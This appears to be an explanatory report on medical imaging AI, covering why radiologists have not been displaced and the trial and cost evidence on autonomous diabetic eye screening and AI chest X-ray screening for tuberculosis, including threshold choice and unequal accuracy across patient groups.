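The requirement for a physician's signature is a strong barrier to replacing radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician performs the final read. Autonomous eye screening, which has its own billing code, is a rare exception. Malpractice insurance is another barrier. Mousa found that standard contracts now often cover only reads that a physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause it calls an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that dropped its radiologists would therefore lose income and have to pay for errors itself.

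Some hospital leaders think these rules are the main thing protecting radiologists' jobs. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and disagrees. Nobody can settle the argument with employment figures, because the rules prevent hospitals from trying to replace radiologists with AI.

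The supply of radiologists responds slowly to demand because their training is long. Departures also limit supply, though probably less. The share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology. But researchers at NYU Langone Health found that radiologists leave at a lower rate than other healthcare providers and concluded that departures are not a primary cause of the shortage (AuntMinnie's *Attrition isn’t to blame for radiologist shortage in U.S*).

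The simplest explanation is that the software hasn't yet saved much time. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists use AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those trying or using it in radiology reported a high degree of success. The small rise in reads per shift fits this explanation. Limited time savings are probably the main reason so few radiologists have lost their jobs to software so far, because the other four explanations matter only once software saves a substantial amount of work. Better software would also remove this reason more quickly than the others.

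### Faster reads and more scans

Radiologists' productivity has already risen sharply once, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, it rose 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year, according to Mousa. The median time to report an X-ray for patients discharged from emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38 after the switch to digital. Imaging per insured American rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

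Economists call it a Jevons paradox when using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount that people use. Here the resource is radiologists' time. The history shows that this can happen, but not how much of the growth came from digital images, because scanners also got faster in those years and doctors found new uses for them.

An invented example shows how large the response has to be. A read again costs $12 in radiologist's time. Software then cuts the cost by 20%, to $9.60. Total reading work is the number of reads multiplied by the time each takes, so if software saves a share *s* of the time, volume must rise by

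1 ÷ (1 − *s*) − 1

for the total to stay level. The answer depends on the time saved, which can be larger than the fall in cost because the hospital also pays for the software.

| Time saved per read | Radiologist's time | Software fee | Cost per read | Rise in volume needed | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $9.60 | $0 | $9.60 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 30% | $8.40 | $1.20 | $9.60 | 43% | 1.6 |
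| 40% | $7.20 | $2.40 | $9.60 | 67% | 2.3 |

Elasticity measures how strongly volume responds to cost. Here, volume grows by a factor of (12 ÷ 9.60) raised to the power of the elasticity. If the software is free, an elasticity of 1 is enough to keep radiologists as busy as before. If the software saves 40% of their time but the software company keeps half of the benefit, the price falls by the same 20%, and keeping radiologists as busy would take an elasticity above 2.

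Even an elasticity of 1 with respect to the price of the read is unlikely, because the read is only part of the price of a scan. If the whole scan costs $120, saving $2.40 on the read makes it 2% cheaper. For that to raise volume by 25%, the elasticity of demand for scans would have to be about 11, which is implausible, especially as insured patients don't pay the full price. Shorter waits are more likely to raise volume. A doctor who can get a CT result in an hour will order scans that would have been pointless with a two-day wait.

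Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to software, such as an ageing population. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If software had cut the time per read by 20% over those years, the growth would have exactly cancelled the saving. But even with faster reads, hospitals may not always be able to do more scans, because they also need people to run the scanners. The American College of Radiology describes shortages of technologists and support staff as an increasingly important limit on imaging.

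### Why wages are a better signal than employment

When training places cap the number of radiologists, demand can fall without reducing employment. Suppose hospitals want 40,000 radiologists at current pay but only 38,000 exist. If software then does the work of 1,500, hospitals still employ all 38,000, and the only immediate change is that unfilled jobs fall from 2,000 to 500. Someone looking only at employment would miss the fall in demand.

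Patients also can't get an insurer to pay for an AI read in place of a radiologist's, although they can show an X-ray to a chatbot. In many other industries, a company with a cheaper way of doing something can sell it directly to customers, and established workers lose business if customers like it. Radiologists' steady employment is partly a result of the rules, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to workers with less legal protection, such as programmers or translators.

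In Doximity's survey, radiologists' pay rose relative to other doctors' pay. If software were reducing the need for radiologists, hospitals would compete less for them and their relative pay would fall. The rise in pay is better evidence against displacement so far than the number of radiologists in work.

Wages can also be a misleading measure of demand, because many American radiologists earn a fee for each read. At $12 a read, a radiologist who reads 15 images an hour brings in $180. If software lets her read 18, she brings in $216 until insurers lower the fee. Her pay would rise because the software had taken over some of her work. Fees do tend to fall over time, and Medicare's payments to radiologists fell 25% between 2005 and 2021 after inflation, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Report Finds Substantial Decrease in Radiologist Reimbursement* (2023). Pay per hour and pay per read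 are therefore more informative than annual income, which also rises when radiologists work extra shifts.

### Automating the easy part or the hard part

Software could also raise or lower radiologists' pay, depending on which of their tasks it takes over. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018 to find out why automation raised wages in some and lowered them in others.

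They treat each job as a bundle of tasks that the same worker has to perform. Some tasks are expert, meaning few people can do them without training. If machines take over the easier tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones, so fewer people qualify for the job and wages rise. If machines take over the hardest tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment grows and wages fall.

Accounting and inventory clerks illustrate the difference. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost pricing and record-keeping to computers and still counted and stocked shelves.

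| 1980 to 2018 | Real hourly wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |

Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise a task requires by the rarity and specialisation of the words in its official description, which is ingenious but indirect. Their model also assumes that demand for an occupation's output has an elasticity above 1. They acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because higher productivity satisfied the demand for accounts.

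Software that clears obviously normal mammograms or types up routine findings takes over the easier work. Radiologists would be left with the difficult images, and the theory predicts that there would be fewer of them and they would be paid more. Software that makes the diagnosis takes over the expert task, and a radiographer or nurse could then do much of the rest, such as checking image quality and explaining the result.

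Software that grades retinal photographs can have opposite effects on two groups of workers. It threatens the pay of technicians who grade all day, because grading is the expert part of their job. Ophthalmologists also operate on eyes, and grading is one of their easier tasks, so the software leaves them more time for surgery.

In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect diagnostic AI to take over expert work. They predict that doctors' wages may fall, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants may gain work that only doctors can do now. They also expect medical associations to resist, which matters because the theory depends on new people entering the job. Inventory clerks need no licence, but the law can keep nurses out of image reading long after software has made them capable of it, and radiologists' pay would then stay high.

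When automation changes how much expertise a job requires, the theory predicts that wages and employment will move in opposite directions. So far, both have risen for radiologists, which is what happens when there is more work to do.

### Early signs of displacement

Displacement would probably show up first among radiologists who work remotely and mostly read mammograms or plain X-rays, because they have few other duties and developers have concentrated on those images. If advertised pay for these jobs fell while pay for radiologists who perform procedures kept rising, software would be a likely cause. Advertised pay is easy to track and changes sooner than the average income of employed radiologists.

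A second sign would be vacancies and turnaround times both falling while the number of scans grew faster than the number of radiologists. Reads per shift would have to rise much faster than the recent 9% in seven years for this to happen. In the lung-clot study, scans per radiologist doubled largely because fewer radiologists were reading more scans, so that figure can't replace reads per shift.

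Layoffs or a drop in applications for training could also be misread as signs that AI has reduced demand for radiologists. A practice may lay off radiologists because it has just merged with a competitor, and the number of practices with radiologists fell 14.7% between 2014 and 2023. Fewer students might apply for training only because they believe the predictions. Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries about such a drop because it would worsen the shortage even if the predictions were wrong.

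If demand for radiologists fell, their total number would be one of the last figures to change. About 960 leave the profession each year at the 2022 rate, so employers could need 2.5% fewer radiologists each year without dismissing anyone. More than 5,000 residents are already in training, and most of them will be looking for work by 2030.

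## Whether automated reading reaches people who lacked it

The shortage of American radiologists is mild by world standards. *Medical imaging and nuclear medicine* (Hricak, Abdel-Wahab and colleagues, 2021) reported about 98 radiologists per million people in high-income countries and 1.9 per million in low-income ones. *Estimated number of ophthalmologists worldwide* (Resnikoff, Lansingh and colleagues, 2020) put the corresponding averages for ophthalmologists at 76 and 3.7. At those rates, a low-income country of 20 million people would have 38 radiologists and 74 ophthalmologists.

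Software could do the most good where there is hardly anyone to read an image. But a patient needs more than a read:

- a camera or X-ray machine close enough to reach
- a usable image
- a result
- a completed referral, if the result is positive
- treatment the patient can afford

Software directly supplies only the result of the reading, not a camera in a village or money for laser treatment. It can make patients more likely to complete a referral, because they hear about the problem before leaving the clinic. It can also make a usable image harder to get, because it may reject photographs that a person could have read.

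### Why more screening may add little treatment

In an invented example, 1,000 people in a district have diabetic eye disease that needs treatment. Screening reaches 30% of them, and the software flags 90% of those screened. A third of the people flagged see a specialist, and 80% of those receive treatment.

| People with the disease | Now | Screening doubles | Screening doubles, but specialists are full | Screening doubles, and two-thirds of referrals are seen |
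|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 300 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Flagged | 270 | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Seen by a specialist | 90 | 180 | 90 | 360 |
| Treated | 72 | 144 | 72 | 288 |

Doubling the share screened doubles the number treated, but 856 of the 1,000 still go untreated. If most referred patients never see a specialist because specialists are fully booked, doubling screening only makes the queue longer, and false alarms lengthen it further.

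### Eye tests during a diabetes appointment

The strongest evidence that autonomous reading gets more people tested comes from the ACCESS trial at an American diabetes centre for young people. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 with no eye exam in the previous six months. In one group, staff photographed patients' eyes at the centre, and software gave the result immediately. The other group got a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the software group had completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group.

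The software probably accounts for only part of this difference. Patients in the software group had the exam at a clinic they were already visiting, so almost anyone who agreed to join the trial would complete it. Photographing patients at the clinic and sending the images to a human reader elsewhere might have produced nearly the same completion rate. The trial had no such group, so it can't separate the effect of the camera from the effect of the software.

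The software flagged 25 of the 81 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the other group, but those patients had been told only that they should have a check, not that they might have a disease. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs estimated the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 referrals were false alarms and about ten were young people with eye disease. None of the 18 people examined in the other group had eye disease.

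Some participants had already used the software in an earlier study, which may have made them more willing to accept it. The FDA has not authorised the software for people this young. One of the researchers, Abràmoff, founded the company that makes it.

The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda gives a cleaner measure of what an immediate result adds. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the trial screened 827 people with diabetes. The researchers randomly assigned the 275 people whom the software would refer to either get their result immediately or wait for a human grader. In the immediate group, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the group that waited. The difference was barely statistically significant, and nearly half of the immediate group still did not go.

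### Freeing specialists' time in Bangladesh

Software can also help by keeping healthy people out of the specialist's queue. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, tested this at a Bangladeshi eye clinic that had more patients than its three specialists could see. Eligible patients with diabetes had the software's exam on all 105 clinic days. On 51 days, chosen at random, those with a clear result could go home without seeing a specialist, while on the other 54 everyone saw one.

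On days when it used the software, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by people with diabetes per specialist hour, including visits that ended with a clear result. That was 40% more than the 1.14 it completed on other days. Specialists saw about 1.12 of these patients an hour on both kinds of day (858 in 763 hours with the software and 920 in 819 hours without it). The gain came from the 331 patients who went home after a clear result.

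The clinic scheduled 0.61 treatments a day for diabetic eye disease with the software and 0.70 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few treatments, the trial was too small to show whether freeing specialists' time leads to more treatment.

Everyone in the trial had already reached an eye clinic. The result is good evidence that software can relieve an overloaded specialist, but it doesn't show that software brings in people who had no care. The gain also depended on a full waiting room, so a clinic that works by appointment would have to book extra patients into the freed time to get the same benefit.

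### Rejected images and long journeys in Thailand

The best-known field study of eye screening software is less encouraging. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed how 11 Thai clinics used Google's software. Nurses there already photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take weeks to reply, so a result within minutes should have been a large improvement.

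But the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because many clinics had no properly darkened room. Slow internet also delayed results. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph. Some nurses worried about sending patients on a long and possibly needless journey, so they discouraged them from joining the study.

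Results from other places suggest that clinics can avoid many of these rejections. In the Bangladesh trial, the software rejected images from 34 of 993 patients, or 3.4%. In the ACCESS trial it rejected none, although the patients were young, and young people's eyes are easier to photograph without drops. Rejection rates differ enough between places that a clinic needs to measure its own.

### Adoption by income and place in the United States

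In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes specific to medical AI. Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and screening for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims. Use was disproportionately high in cities, in richer areas and near academic hospitals. Richer areas have more insured patients and better-funded clinics, so one would expect this pattern when each clinic decides for itself whether the software is profitable.

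A health system can also put the software in poorer areas. Johns Hopkins Medicine began installing autonomous eye screening in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. Patients at those clinics had an average income of about $63,400 in 2019, compared with $90,200 at the others. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared how many patients with diabetes had a yearly eye exam, whether by software or by an ophthalmologist.

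| Share examined | Clinics that got software, 2019 | Same clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black patients | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White patients | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Patients on Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| Patients who prefer another language to English | 45.5% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

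After adjustment for patient differences, the share of patients examined rose 7.6 percentage points more at clinics with the software than at those without it (confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1). Patients on Medicaid gained more than most but still had fewer exams than patients with other insurance. Patients who preferred a language other than English gained little, but the clinics with software had only about 120 of them, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 15.

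Huang and colleagues did not randomise the clinics, and those that got the software may also have promoted eye exams in other ways. Nearly all the patients lived in cities, so the results cannot be generalised to rural areas. The researchers also did not track how many patients with a positive result saw an ophthalmologist. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that the pattern in the insurance claims is inevitable. At least within a city, which clinics get the software probably has a large effect on who benefits.

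### Tuberculosis screening by chest X-ray

The case that software reaches people who had no one to read their images is stronger for tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs. In 2024 about 10.7 million people fell ill with it and 1.23 million died. Roughly one in four people with active TB goes undiagnosed or unreported.

Asking about symptoms misses many people with TB. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) reports that more than 40% of people with laboratory-confirmed TB in India's national survey did not report the usual symptoms. Chest X-rays miss fewer. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* reports that they were abnormal in an average of 83% of confirmed cases across 17 surveys. A team can take a portable X-ray machine to a market or a village, but few countries with a lot of TB can send a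 radiologist with it.

A health worker takes the X-ray, and software gives it a score. People who score above the threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, usually Xpert, which looks for the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. A false alarm therefore leads to a sputum test rather than a trip to a specialist.

The World Health Organization (WHO) advises that software may replace human readers in TB screening for people aged 15 and over, in populations where it recommends screening. WHO made this conditional recommendation in 2021, based on three products and evidence it rates as low in certainty. It approved six products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The recommendation excludes children for lack of evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* explains that TB in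 children often shows up as swollen lymph nodes or faint changes, which are harder to detect than the cavities common in adults.

### Setting a threshold to suit the laboratory

WHO does not set a universal threshold, so each programme has to choose its own. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describe how a team from Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, did this in a crowded district of Manila:

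1. Before the software arrived, radiologists at the site had referred 35% of people for a sputum test. The team ran 641 of the old X-rays through the software and found that a threshold of 27 out of 100 would refer the same share.
2. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.
3. The laboratory could take 30 of these referrals a day, and the site screened up to 87 people, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks it referred 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28.
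4. Eight months later, after talking to staff, the team raised it again, to 32.

The first change was based on only 88 people, so chance could explain why the share was above the limit. The second was based on much more data. At a threshold of 28, the software referred 326 people per 1,000 and the laboratory confirmed 49 cases. At 32, it referred 247 and the laboratory confirmed 42. The higher threshold led to 79 fewer referrals per 1,000 people and may have missed about seven cases. However, the two periods involved different people, and the difference in cases could be due to chance.

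Matching the radiologists' referral rate is quick and makes the software easier for staff to accept. But it doesn't show how many cases the programme misses, because people with low scores and no symptoms never have a sputum test.

A study of 52,835 people in Uganda has a similar gap. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) estimated that the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 has a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises sensitivity to 89.9% and reduces specificity to 83.6%. But a score below 0.1 did not lead to a sputum test, and the researchers assumed that 0.1% of people with such scores had TB. If the true share were 0.3%, sensitivity at the lower threshold would be only 74.5%. The assumption matters this much because 83% of people scored below 0.1, so even a very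 low TB rate among them means many missed cases.

### The cost of finding a case

*Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis* (Johnson, Isooba and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of screening 90,668 people in the same Ugandan programme and shows the cost of using a lower threshold.

| Threshold | Sputum tests per 1,000 people | Cases found per 1,000 | Average cost per case | Cost of each extra case |
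|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 4.8 | $1,151 | – |
| 0.3 | 89 | 5.2 | $1,163 | $1,329 |
| 0.1 | 161 | 5.6 | $1,299 | $2,816 |

Each extra case found by lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 costs more than twice the average cost per case, though that average hardly changes. A programme with a fixed budget might find more cases by keeping the threshold at 0.3 and screening more people.

The number of people screened each day affects the cost per case more than the threshold does. The teams averaged about 47 X-rays a day. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the cost per case would rise to $3,833 at 10 X-rays a day and fall to $985 at 80.

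Costs were much higher in South Africa and Lesotho. *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening* (Harkare, Verjans and colleagues, 2026) covers the screening of 20,023 people there. The programme cost about $20 per person and $5,454 per case. Software accounted for 80 cents of the $20, so making it free would have cut the cost per case by only about $220, or 4%. The largest expense was staff in South Africa and hired vehicles in mountainous Lesotho.

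Bashir and colleagues estimated that a radiologist's read in Pakistan costs about eighty cents. The saving on each read is too small to matter, so the software is valuable there mainly because it lets a team work without a radiologist.

The team in South Africa and Lesotho also tried to save money on sputum tests by first giving people with middling scores a $3.51 blood test for inflammation. Only those with a raised result went on to the $10.51 Xpert test. This approach found 60 cases instead of 72 and raised the cost per case to $7,486, because the blood tests cost more than they saved.

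The share of people with TB varies so much that the same screening method can be good value in one place and poor value in another:

| Programme | People screened | People screened per case found | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manila, 2022–23 | 14,739 | 23 | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2022–25 | 90,668 | 177 | $1,299 |
| Delhi, 2025–26 | 168,568 | 192 | Not reported |
| South Africa and Lesotho, 2022–24 | 20,023 | 278 | $5,454 |

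The Global Fund (2026), a major international funder of TB programmes, now gives lower priority to mass X-ray camps for the general population and prefers to target groups at high risk. The figures above support this. Harkare and colleagues estimate that the cost per case would fall from $5,454 to $2,887 if 1% of the people they screened had TB. X-rays can still be a better way to screen than the alternatives. *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*, a study from Nigeria, found that X-rays with software detected more cases than asking about symptoms, at a lower cost per case.

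### From a high score to treatment

TB programmes lose far fewer people after a positive result than eye screening programmes do. In Delhi's slums, the software flagged 18,377 people and 16,866 of them (92%) completed the laboratory test, which confirmed TB in 877. In Uganda, about 90% of the people flagged gave sputum. In the two eye trials, 64% and 51.5% of people who got an immediate positive result went to their appointment.

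The difference probably comes from where the next step happens. The Delhi teams collected sputum at the screening site and sent it to the laboratory, so patients didn't have to travel. An eye specialist has to examine patients in person, but the clinic could first send the specialist the photographs of flagged patients, as Singapore's mixed model does. That would spare many people with false alarms the journey.

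Laboratory capacity is the next limit on TB screening. According to WHO (2025), only eight of the 30 countries with the most TB reported that more than half of their diagnostic sites had access to rapid molecular tests. Software that flags more people helps little where nobody can test their sputum. New portable tests may ease this limit. RTTNews' *New WHO Guidelines Promote Simple, Accessible TB Detection Tests* (2026) reports that they cost less than half as much as many existing molecular tests. Laboratory testing makes up about $516 of the $1,299 per case in Uganda, so halving its cost would cut the total by about a fifth and make lower thresholds more affordable.

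TB screening with software has clearly produced diagnoses that symptom checks would have missed, but researchers have measured its effect on patients' health much less well. These studies count confirmed cases, and *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* describes the evidence on survival, cure and long-term recovery as limited.

### Unequal accuracy and who benefits

TB software is least accurate for some of the people at highest risk from the disease. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the software performs in different groups. The figures below come from three studies of different products or settings, so they can't be used to rank the products.

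| Groups compared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Without HIV / with HIV | 90% / 82% | 72% / 65% |
| Men / women | 98% / 88% | – |
| No previous TB / previous TB | – | 87.3% / 37.3% |

Advanced HIV weakens the immune response that makes TB visible on an X-ray, so more cases look normal. Scars from an old infection, however, look like active disease and cause false alarms. For every 1,000 people without active TB, the software in the last row would send about 630 for a sputum test if they had had TB before, and about 130 if they had not. At $10.51 a test, this would cost roughly $6,600 and $1,300 respectively. Where the laboratory is already full, these false alarms also leave fewer tests for other people.

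A programme could set a separate threshold for each group, but the benefit was small in the one good test of this. Sung and colleagues found that the score at which 2% of people would have TB was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over, so a single threshold treats people at very different risk alike. Setting thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity.

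Thresholds also have to change with the software. Chen and colleagues describe an update to one product that raised its typical scores. If a programme had kept its old threshold, specificity would have fallen from 45.8% to 23.1%, causing about 40% more false alarms among the same patients.

Few economic studies consider who gains and who loses from such errors. *Economic Evaluations and Equity in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Santana, 2025) reviewed research up to March 2023 on software for skin, brain and lung images. Only one of the nine studies examined fairness. That study covered 129,819 images and found that software missed disease more often in some groups defined by sex, ethnicity or income. Some of the eye screening products in the London comparison raised false alarms more often in some groups than in others.

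Software that is less accurate for a group can still help that group if nobody would otherwise read their images. The benefit depends on what staff do with a low score. Suppose 100 people with HIV have TB, 60 of them have symptoms, and a clinic used to test only those 60. The clinic then adds software that has a sensitivity of 82% both for people with symptoms and for people without. If staff test everyone who has symptoms or a high score, they find about 93 of the 100 cases. If they test only people who have both, to use fewer tests, they find about 49, down from 60 before the clinic added the software.
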